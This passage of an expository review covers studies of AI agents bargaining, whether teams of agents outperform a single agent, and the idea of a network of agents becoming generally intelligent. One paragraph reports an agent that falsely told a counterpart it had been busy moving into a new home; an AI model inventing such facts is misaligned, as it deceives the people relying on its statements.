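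The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. Claude also decided from the interviews who counted as aggressive. In contrast, Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that a much larger competition between AI negotiators, by Vaccaro and colleagues, identified prompting strategy as a central influence on results. That competition ran 182,812 negotiations with prompts from 286 people. A carefully designed prompt may affect results more than a brief request to be tough.

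People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice that they had done worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. A satisfied customer is therefore weak evidence that an agent bargains well, because the customer doesn't know what price a better agent would have got.

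The agents' understanding of their own principals was uneven. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had inferred his taste accurately from a short interview, but it didn't know he owned that snowboard and could not ask. Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online instead of acting as an agent. The outing still took place, but an agent that invents facts about its principal would be dangerous in a negotiation where the other side relies on them.

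*Project Deal* shows that agents can find partners, haggle in ordinary language and reach agreements that people are willing to carry out. It gives much less evidence about how they would deal with strangers, because the participants were volunteers from the same company who would see one another afterwards, and Anthropic did not set out to make the market competitive. Every agent was also a version of Claude, and two such agents may share habits, such as splitting the difference, that make agreement easier. The experiment can't show whether these agents would recognise the habits of another company's model, or resist a model that tried to exploit their own habits.

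### Whether more capable models bargain better

Other studies of models from several companies also found that stronger models tend to get better deals. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and homes. The buyer knew its budget, and the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall and GPT-3.5 the worst. In a separate test of six Qwen models of different sizes, the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

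Some of the failures had little to do with the other agent. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with a large budget accepted higher prices than those with a small one, even though both were told to get the lowest price and sellers could not see either budget. The larger budget seems to have made the buyers give in sooner.

In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, five models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. The best negotiator was o3, which took on average 77.0% of the gain as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer, the highest share in each role. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at roughly twice theirs, and it then made large concessions. It closed more than 95% of the deals that could benefit both sides.

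Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as a way to discover how much each buyer will pay. In their results, o3 took 88.4% of the gain when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% when it sold to a copy of itself. But a fixed schedule of concessions could produce a similar pattern, because a buyer that gives in early will pay more even if the seller treats every buyer the same. The instructions also told every agent to open aggressively and concede gradually, so o3 did not have to invent the strategy.

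A strong negotiator's success against a weak opponent could look like manipulation. In some cases no price could suit both sides, so the right result was no deal. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 still sold below its own limit 11.5% of the time. This never happened when o3 played both sides.

Liang and Xu compared agents with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a mathematical standard for reasoning about another party's knowledge. Each side's plan is the best response to the other's, and each side updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as offers arrive. A buyer and a seller negotiate a contract for a quantity of goods. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller initially considers both equally likely. In this equilibrium, if the seller goes first, it proposes a contract that suits only a buyer with high demand, who accepts it. A buyer with low demand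 makes a counteroffer, which reveals the low demand, and the two agree in the second round.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible gain. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal negotiators. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal, as the agents' instructions said, the models kept only 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for the ideal. Liang and Xu treat this penalty for delay as a stress test, since a round between agents takes only seconds. The strongest models took the most rounds, and Liang and Xu think these models were searching for a good contract by proposing and revising. The agents therefore got most of the value without the quick inferences about the other side's knowledge that the equilibrium calls for.

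More capable models created more value. The three strongest secured 98.9% of the possible gain, compared with 91.0% for the three weakest. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest never did. But avoiding a loss on your own side takes arithmetic and attention to instructions, not theory of mind, so part of what looks like skill in dealing with others is ordinary competence.

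General capability predicted less well which side got more of the gain. When copies of the same model negotiated, buyers got 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, was highly capable by other measures but kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to another company's model. So upgrading to a more capable agent of the same family, as the Opus users did in *Project Deal*, may help more reliably than switching to a capable agent from another company. Liang and Xu did not test Claude, so their results can't be compared directly with those of *Project Deal*.

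Even these differences were smaller than the effect of how patient the two sides were, which each agent's instructions stated as a number. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the agents divided the gain. The agents also received the payoff formulas and the probabilities of high and low demand. They had to use this information but didn't have to work out what kind of situation they were in.

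### Training a small model to sell

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a small model overtook a much stronger one at bargaining through practice at bargaining alone, which suggests that bargaining does not depend on general ability. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to sell one product to three buyers in separate private chats. The seller could send only seven messages in total, so it had to decide which buyers to focus on.

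A program gave each attempted sale a score of 1 for a deal at the list price, 0 for a deal at cost or no deal, and −1 for trying to sell below cost. Over 72 training updates, the model first learned not to sell at a loss, then to close more deals, and finally to find the buyer with the largest budget. To do this, it quoted the list price to everyone, saw who raised their offer, and sent its remaining messages to that buyer.

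Liu and colleagues then changed the market by using five buyers instead of three, drawing budgets from a different distribution, and letting buyers choose their own opening offers.

| Seller | Score, original market | Score, changed market | Deals with richest buyer, original | Deals with richest buyer, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 0.580 | 0.540 | 99.5% | 70.7% |
| Same model before training | −0.151 | 0.059 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
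| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 0.400 | 38.2% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.046 | 0.241 | 42.9% | 69.1% |

In the original market, the small model scored almost five times as high as GPT-5.1, which was much more capable in general. Skill at this kind of bargaining can therefore come from narrow training. The small model also learned to infer a buyer's hidden budget from their behaviour, so narrow training can produce a simple form of modelling others.

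The trained model kept its skill in the changed market, but its advantage shrank. In the original market, every buyer opened with a similarly low offer, so a seller could learn nothing about budgets from the opening offers. In the changed market, the buyer with the highest opening offer was also the richest 63.7% of the time, so a seller could do fairly well by picking that buyer. The trained model was only slightly better at finding the richest buyer than a seller using this strategy, and most of its remaining lead came from holding out for higher prices.

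It is unknown whether the seller would hold out against an entirely unfamiliar buyer. The buyers in the changed market were three versions of one model from different points in a single training run, and the seller had practised against one of them. The test covered only selling, so it can't show whether the training helped with any other task.

A pilot study by Bergemann and colleagues also tested agents against new counterparts. They trained two small Qwen models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. After this training, the smaller model increased its share of the gain as a buyer from 22.4% to 40.8% against GPT-4.1, and from 11.2% to 36.1% against o3-mini. It had not trained against either, so some of what it learned by imitation carried over to new opponents.

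They then used reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the only opponent, which erased the improvement. The smaller model's share as a buyer fell back to 20.4% against GPT-4.1 and 11.6% against o3-mini. Bergemann and colleagues blame the scoring, which gave an agent no credit for the result if it walked away, even when walking away was right, so it learned to close deals on poor terms. Imitation, by contrast, had made the larger model so demanding as a seller that fewer than half of the possible deals went through.

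The two studies suggest that bargaining skill can transfer to somewhat different buyers, prices and models without extending beyond bargaining. Stronger models also bargain better than weaker ones, which shows that general capability helps too. A developer can therefore produce a good negotiator through either bargaining skill or general capability, and it isn't possible to tell which from the price the negotiator gets.

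### When both sides can gain

In the bike example, every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. Many real dealings have *mixed motives*, where the parties' interests conflict in some ways and coincide in others. If the seller could fix the bike's latch for $5 and the repair were worth $15 to the buyer, including it would add $10 to their joint gain. To find such a deal, an agent has to learn what the other side cares about besides the price.

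A negotiating agent also has to know what its principal cares about. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), 180 people compared pairs of negotiations. A score that combined the buyer's saving, the reduction from the opening price and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted predicted people's choices better than profit alone. Its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But even the combined score would have rated the duplicate snowboard highly, because the board matched the owner's taste almost perfectly.

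The older models that Oh and colleagues tested sometimes failed at simpler things. As a buyer, GPT-4o-mini offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and agreed. People rarely bargain this way, because the seller can infer from a lowered offer that the earlier price was acceptable to the buyer.

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, tested mixed motives more directly. Entrants built agents for simulated social situations written in text, from negotiations to problems in which everyone benefits if enough people contribute. The organisers measured how well the agents found opportunities for mutual gain in new situations and with new partners. They reported that the agents fell well short of cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The agents used models available in 2024,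 so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The contest's design is still useful, because an agent that has only learned to haggle would have trouble with so many kinds of situation.

The fourth premise, that agents can now model others, therefore has only partial support. Strong models bargain competently and can pass written tests of theory of mind, but a good opening price and a sensible rule for making concessions could explain much of their success at haggling.

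A change to the bike sale could separate the two explanations. Suppose the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $35 because it wrongly believes that nobody sells a replacement for the broken latch. A seller's agent that follows a rule for concessions will lower its price, while one that works out why the offer is low will point to a shop that sells the part and keep its price the same. In a second version, the buyer knows about the part but has only $35, so telling it about the shop doesn't help, and the seller has to lower its price or find another buyer. The tests could also include misunderstandings that the agent's developers did not anticipate and counterparts from several companies. An agent that finds out which buyer it is facing and responds correctly to each under those conditions would give much better evidence of theory of mind than one that sells the bike for $65.

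## Whether several agents can do more than one

The two agents in the bike sale worked for different people, but many teams of agents work for a single person or company. A company that handles insurance appeals might have one agent read the policy, another read the medical records and a third write the letter, with an orchestrator to combine their work. If such a team could do things that no single agent can, developers could make AI more capable by connecting agents, without waiting for better models.

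A fair test of whether several agents can do more than one gives both sides the same model, tools and computing power, so that only the organisation differs. Teams usually use more computing power, and some also have better models or extra tools, so a team may win more appeals than a single agent for those reasons alone.

### Five arrangements on the same budget

Kim and colleagues ran this comparison in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026), a revised version of a study they first released in December 2025. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team: independent, centralised under an orchestrator, decentralised with debate, and hybrid. Independent teams joined their members' answers at the end without comparing them or taking a vote.

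The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withdrew an older model before it could be tested on the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member got fewer rounds.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
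|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

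The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% in financial analysis means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide. The orchestrator could have separate agents study the news, a company's official filings and the effects on its operations, and then combine what they found. A single agent searched these sources one after another and covered too little. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third do the crafting. Messages between the agents used up some of the budget, which the single agent could use for the task itself.

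Across the benchmarks, a single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Every team also has to condense what its members know into messages, which loses some of the information.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong single agent leaves less to gain, while the team still has to pay for coordination. The threshold comes from a statistical model that they fitted to all 260 results, in which the effect of adding agents is

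$$0.040 - 0.236\,s$$

where $s$ is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale with 0 as the average. The effect turns negative when $s$ is above 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%.

This threshold is only a rough guide. The estimate of 0.040 is so uncertain that the true value could be zero or negative, which would lower the threshold. The office tasks don't fit, because the single agent scored well above 45% and a decentralised team still did better. Kim and colleagues also stopped treating the pattern as confirmed once they accounted for having only six benchmarks. Still, the threshold fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. If it holds more widely, a team that helps on a task today may reduce performance when the underlying model improves.

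The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success among results that Kim and colleagues held back for testing. A much simpler version that uses only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so detailed measurements of how a team coordinates add very little to predictions of its success rate. The full model is better at choosing between arrangements. It identified the best of the five for 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a version that used only capability. However, these cases came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit the model.

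### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computing work results from failures of coordination, based on records of what the agents did. They don't mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers.

The difference in failed tasks is much smaller. On average, a single agent failed 53% of tasks, an independent team 63% and a centralised team 54%. By this measure, the independent team amplified errors by a factor of about 1.2 and the centralised team hardly at all. The larger amplification figures were also not significantly related to success once the statistical model included the other measurements.

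Central checking did catch some mistakes. In an appeal, an orchestrator could notice that one agent had used last year's policy and another this year's, whereas an independent team would put both policies in the letter. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents left out information they had already found, compared with 8% for centralised teams. But coordination also creates mistakes that a single agent can't make, such as misreading another agent's message. These occurred in about 2% of cases with centralised teams and 12% with hybrid ones.

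### One agent playing every part

If a team's members are all copies of one model and serve one principal, a single agent can play each part in turn. For the insurance appeal, it would first receive the policy reader's instructions and write down its findings, then do the same for the records reader and the letter writer. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of this idea and an experiment testing it.

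Copies of a model differ only in their instructions, their tools and the text they have seen. At step $t$, the team's next message $m_t$ is a random draw from the model $b$:

$$m_t \sim b(\,\cdot \mid p_t, h_{t-1})$$

where $p_t$ is the instructions for the current role and $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far. It makes no difference to this formula whether a separate agent or the same agent in a new role writes the message. If the single agent starts with the same history as the team, its first message has the same probabilities, so the next history does too, and so on to the end.

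The proof needs three conditions. A tool must have the same effect whenever an agent makes the same request. The choice of who acts next must depend only on the visible history and the tools' results. The model must either choose its words by a fixed rule or use the same random numbers in both cases.

The model must also see the same text at each step as the team member it is simulating. Members of a real team often see only part of the record, so an exact simulation would have to hide the rest. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues instead kept everything in one conversation, which could help or distract the single agent.

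The researchers who built OneFlow, a program that designs teams of agents, tested teams of GPT-4o mini agents on coding, mathematics and reading questions, then had one agent play all the parts. The single agent scored the same as OneFlow's teams or up to 0.7 percentage points higher on all six main benchmarks. Its scores were usually within two points of those of teams designed by an older program, AFlow, but on one set of questions it scored 68.4 to the team's 72.1. Many of these problems don't require an agent by Kim and colleagues' definition, so they are a weak test of teamwork. The single agent also matched the teams at planning trips with tools, which is closer to an agent's usual work.

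A single agent that plays every role in one conversation can also save money. Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and they can store intermediate calculations for tokens they have already read. Suppose three roles need the same 1,000 tokens of case notes and each adds 200 tokens for the next. Three agents with separate storage would process 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens, or 3,600 in total. A single agent would process the first 1,000 and then only the 200 new tokens at each of the next two steps, or 1,400 in total. Xu and colleagues estimated that ideal storage of this kind would cut the cost of using GPT-4o mini on one set of mathematics problems from $0.62 to $0.39. But when they measured speed on an open model, the single agent was only about as fast as the separate ones.

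The simulation argument implies that if a team of copies solves a problem, the model could already solve it if given the right instructions in the right order. Often a person or a design program supplies that order. Dividing the work on an appeal into reading, comparing and writing may help a lot, but one agent can follow the same plan.

### The same budget for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested single agents that didn't imitate a team. They gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while it reasons, not counting the question and the final answer. The questions, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a company's founder, required linking several facts.

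Their theoretical argument uses the *data processing inequality*, a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a medical record can't reveal more about the patient than the full record does. Anyone who can answer from the summary could also answer from the record, by first writing the same summary. The best possible single agent therefore makes no more errors than the best possible agent that sees only the messages.

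The inequality compares ideal agents, so it doesn't guarantee that a real single agent will do better than several. A real model may fail to use a crucial line in a long record but use it when it appears in a short summary.

In the experiments, a single agent usually did about as well as a team, or better. Four models answered two sets of questions, alone and in five kinds of team. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% correct, teams that passed the work from one agent to the next averaged 37.9%, and teams that debated averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents averaged 42.6% and debating teams 42.0%. Teams did better with a limit of 100 tokens, but that was too little for either to reason usefully.

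With the same limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 250 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and about twice as many as a team that worked in sequence, yet the team got fewer answers right. The team explored more possibilities but sometimes drifted from the question, while the single agent more often stopped too early.

### What the extra tokens buy

Developers report much larger benefits from teams. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature in which several Claude agents research a topic. In Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 helpers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

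The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, though this figure doesn't show how many more it used than the single Opus agent. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance in Anthropic's evaluation. Much of the team's gain may therefore have come from doing more work, which a single agent might also have done if allowed more tokens.

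A developer could reply that a single agent can't always make good use of a larger budget. Tran and Kiela's single agents improved by less than one percentage point when their limit rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. Teams whose members answered separately, with a judge choosing among the answers, improved from 33.3% to 42.0%, though in that experiment this only brought them level with the single agents. Web research is a more promising job for a team, because more tokens let it read more sources. Even if organising agents into a team adds no ability, it may be a practical way to turn more money into better results.

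Extra tokens don't reliably produce better results, though. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks totalling 3,302 tasks. They used GPT-4.1 throughout and repeated everything three times. Each design could use as many tokens as its procedure required, within the same limits on steps per agent run.

Only one design, EvoAgent, which repeatedly rewrites its agents' instructions, beat the single agent overall. It got 79.7% correct, compared with 76.7%, and used 1.27 times as many tokens. About two thirds of its net gain came from a single benchmark of reasoning problems, so the advantage may not carry over to other work. The other five designs scored between 1.7 and 8.8 points below the single agent. One of them, ChatEval, used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent. It did better at following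 detailed writing instructions, with 85% correct compared with 63%, but solved only 4% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 49%.

The results changed again on GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. EvoAgent lost its advantage, while a design called Jarvis scored 46.7% to the single agent's 37.6% and used fewer tokens. With a different model, Qwen3-32B, every team, including Jarvis, did worse than the single agent. Fu and colleagues ran the GAIA tests only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

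### How large a team should be

A group of *n* agents that can all write to one another has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496. If each agent writes only to a coordinator, the number of connections grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the coordinator has more to read.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Their title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers can slow a software project. In most of their eight tasks, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose as more were added.

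The team-size experiment doesn't show that eight agents work best, because it didn't measure the quality of the applications and the total number of tokens kept rising with team size. If one agent used 10,000 tokens and each of eight used 4,000, the average per agent would fall by 60%, but the whole job would use more than three times as many tokens.

Kim and colleagues measured success with one to nine agents. A team using the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven members, while debating teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven. The best team size therefore depends on the model and how the agents are arranged.

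### A vote among three agents

Another way to use several agents is to give each the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents have to decide whether a patient's notes satisfy the insurer's rule, and each is right with probability $p$. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three agents decide by majority vote and each is independently right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

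If the agents always make the same errors, a majority vote is right as often as one agent. Three copies of a model that read the same outdated policy are likely to give the same wrong answer. Real agents usually fall between making identical errors and making independent ones. If three agents share one answer in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, agents that are right 60% of the time reach 62.4% by voting.

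Voting can also be useless in cases that the average success rate doesn't show. On most of METR's medium-length tasks, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of the others, a majority vote over three attempts would succeed no more often than a single attempt, because voting doesn't change a success rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

One agent can hold such a vote by answering several times. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, taking the most common of five answers raised GPT-4o mini's score on school mathematics problems from 87.1% to 92.6%, but lowered its score on a harder set from 50.9% to 37.7%. The formula doesn't explain such a large drop, so the benefit of voting has to be tested on each kind of task.

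Letting the agents discuss their answers first may make the result worse. Fu and colleagues looked at 371 school mathematics problems for which they could compare ChatEval's first answer with its last. The agents changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to correct ones. In one case, the correct answer was still in the agents' messages but was missing from the final output.

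### What one agent can't simulate

The simulation argument covers copies of one model that serve one principal and can share everything they know. It doesn't apply when another party has private information. Let $C$ now be everything the patient's agent knows, $Y$ the correct answer about the scan, and $M$ the insurer's reply. Information theory gives

$$I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;M \mid C)$$

The last term measures how much the reply reveals about the answer beyond what the patient's agent already knew. If the reply only summarised $C$, as the messages do in Tran and Kiela's proof, this term would be zero. The insurer's reply draws on records that the patient's agent can't open, so the term can be large. A single agent with access to both sets of files could answer the question alone, but privacy and commercial secrecy usually prevent such access.

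Separate legal authority is another exception, and it also applies to the scan. One model could play both the patient's agent and the insurer's and predict that the insurer will approve the scan, but the prediction wouldn't oblige the insurer to pay. Only the insurer, or an agent acting with its permission, can approve the scan. The two sides also have different interests, so neither has much reason to let the other's agent act for both.

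Together, the patient's and insurer's agents can do things neither could do alone, because of their combined access and authority. They would have this advantage even if both ran on the same model, so it isn't evidence that connecting them has created any new intelligence.

A single agent also can't exactly imitate a different model. In principle, a team of models with different strengths could do better than any of its members, but so far the benefit has been small. Xu and colleagues found that an automatically designed team combining GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku scored at most slightly higher than the best team built from only one of those models. Kim and colleagues found that mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. The patient's agent and the insurer's may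 use different models, but their exchange doesn't require them to.

Having different tools lets a team of agents do more than one agent only if one agent can't have all the tools. A company can usually give a single agent every tool that a team would use. But an insurer won't give a patient's agent the tool that approves payments, because that agent doesn't have the authority to approve them.

Limited context is a better reason to use a team for one principal. A long medical history may not fit in a model's context window, or may be so cluttered that the model misses what matters. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text the agents received. A team working in sequence did better than a single agent when 70% of the text was replaced with random tokens, and also when 70% was masked. Adding irrelevant sentences did not reverse the single agent's lead. One question about a scan rarely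 involves that much text, although an appeal with years of records might.

Finally, one agent that plays every part has to play them one at a time, which can be slower. If a patient wants prices from six imaging centres and each call takes four minutes, one agent needs 24 minutes, while six agents could finish in about four. But teams aren't always faster. Wu and colleagues' team of agents with a central coordinator took 214 seconds on average to build a web application, compared with 160 seconds for Claude Code, which they used to represent single agents. The patient's agent doesn't need the insurer's agent for speed, since the insurer may take 15 days to decide.

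Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two share the work. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist and the study's senior author, blames a lack of social intelligence rather than a lack of coding skill. A developer can avoid losses from poor communication by using one agent, but a patient has to deal with the insurer. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in situations where agents were instructed to help and lost nothing by doing so, and found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

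Agents from different developers also lack a shared plan. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that such agents will often need to work out how to communicate as they go, because fixed protocols are too rigid for the variety of real situations. It adds that few benchmarks test long collaborations in which each agent sees only part of the situation.

The scan question involves two parties but doesn't always require two agents. If the insurer's API lists the scan as covered with prior approval, the patient's agent can read the answer from a database. An insurer's agent becomes useful when the database has no field for the question, such as what the insurer would accept in place of missing physiotherapy notes.

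## Whether a network of agents could itself be generally intelligent

A network of agents could be generally intelligent even if each agent did only one kind of work, such as translating, reading scans or checking insurance policies. If a thousand such agents could find one another and pass on tasks, a person might send almost any question into the network and get a good answer.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use the term *patchwork AGI* for a network of agents that is generally intelligent as a whole. They consider it highly plausible that AGI will first appear in this form. They worry that developers, who mostly test models one at a time, might not notice when it does.

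The hypothesis depends on four premises:

1. AI agents have uneven skills.
2. Some agents are good at what others can't do.
3. Agents can find one another and exchange work cheaply.
4. Buyers have an economic reason to use many specialised agents instead of one general agent.

### Drexler's network of services

Before today's agents existed, Drexler (2019) proposed *Comprehensive AI Services* in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In this model, general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of services that each do a limited job. He pictures all possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. A broad service is a large tile, similar services lie next to each other, and the system sends each task to the service that covers it.

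Drexler's system includes a service that develops new services for tasks that no existing service covers. It is slow at first because it has to build the new service before work on the task can start. Without it, the collection would have many skills but no way to learn another, so it would not be intelligent by Chollet's definition. The system's generality therefore depends heavily on this service. If people have to develop every new service, the network is not general by itself.

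Drexler's main evidence is human organisations, which do things no individual can. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another, so different people can learn them at the same time, and there would be little benefit in one person doing all three. He expects AI systems to divide knowledge and work for the same reasons.

He wrote before large language models showed that one system could translate, write software and answer medical questions. Developers still adapt these models to particular jobs, so his picture of specialised services is still partly right. But they no longer have to join many narrow systems to get breadth, since a single model can have a lot of it from the start.

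### Gaps that agents share

AI agents' skills are uneven. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that models could reason at PhD level about hard problems and still make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They also noted that most models' time horizons on software tasks were below three hours. That figure is now out of date, but OpenAI's coding agents still succeed at some kinds of technical work three times as often as at others.

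For a network to be general, its members must also have different gaps. Suppose each of three agents fails at 20% of all kinds of task. If their gaps are independent, all three fail at only 0.8% (0.2³) and the network could in principle do the rest, but if their gaps are the same, the network still fails at 20%. Some important gaps seem to be shared. For example, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any points for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

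Tomašev and colleagues illustrate complementary skills with a financial report. One agent searches for news and filings, another extracts the figures, and a third analyses them by running code. Tomašev and colleagues say the group can do financial analysis, which none of its members can do alone.

That is true of the agents in the example, but mainly because each lacks the others' tools. One agent with all the tools could attempt the whole report, and single agents sometimes succeeded at such analysis in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

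Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, because the members are copies of one general model with different instructions. The gains often come from working in parallel. They consider it an open question whether such a group can become more intelligent than its members.

A harness can make an agent more specialised. If a developer builds knowledge of insurance appeals into the harness and makes the agent follow the usual steps of an appeal, the agent may get better at appeals and worse at everything else. Tomašev and colleagues expect many such agents to appear, which would give a network more varied skills to combine.

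### Cheap messages and cheap models

Tomašev and colleagues think that shared protocols such as MCP and A2A may matter as much as the agents' skills. Few agents will deal with one another if connecting them remains expensive, but if standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can make it safe. They compare this with electricity and information technology, which made companies much more productive only after they had reorganised.

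Coordination can remain difficult even when agents communicate easily. The best coding agents, for example, can exchange unlimited text but lose nearly half their capability when two share a job.

The economic premise is that a top model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least three quarters each year. Suppose a task costs 40 cents with a general agent and 10 cents with a specialist. If both prices fall by three quarters each year, after two years the general agent will cost 2.5 cents and the specialist about 0.6. The specialist will still cost a quarter as much, but the saving will have shrunk from 30 cents to less than 2.

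A company with millions of tasks a day would still want that saving, but a customer with one unusual task might not bother to find a specialist and check its work. Economic pressure therefore favours specialists for common tasks, while a general intelligence also has to handle rare ones.

### How to recognise a general network

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, in enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. An evaluator would track the hardest tasks the best groups of agents can do and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. Another sign would be a stable group of agents that exchange a lot of information. They warn that a network may become generally intelligent gradually, with no clear moment when it does.

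A test of whether a network of agents is generally intelligent has to separate new abilities from combined access to private files and permissions. An evaluator should give the network's strongest agent all of the network's information, tools, permissions and computing budget, in a simulation if necessary. Only tasks that the network can do and this agent still can't would be evidence of new abilities.

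The phrase "no member can solve alone" is also ambiguous. If a switchboard forwarded every question to one of 1,000 specialists that together covered everything people can do, the network would have the breadth of AGI, though no member would. It would pass the test if the phrase means that no member can do all the tasks. It would fail if the phrase applies to each task separately, because some specialist could do each one alone.

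Two kinds of task would show how much a network can do beyond passing requests to the right agent. The first kind requires several skills at once. For example, to deal with a recorded phone call in Portuguese about a disputed bill, a network has to understand speech, translate, do arithmetic and know the insurance rules. The second kind consists of tasks the network's builders had not planned for, since a general system must be able to learn. A network that solved both kinds, after its strongest member had failed with the same resources, would be good evidence for patchwork AGI.

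### One learner and ten specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a mathematical argument for networks in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They compare one system that learns every task with a set of specialists that each learn one.

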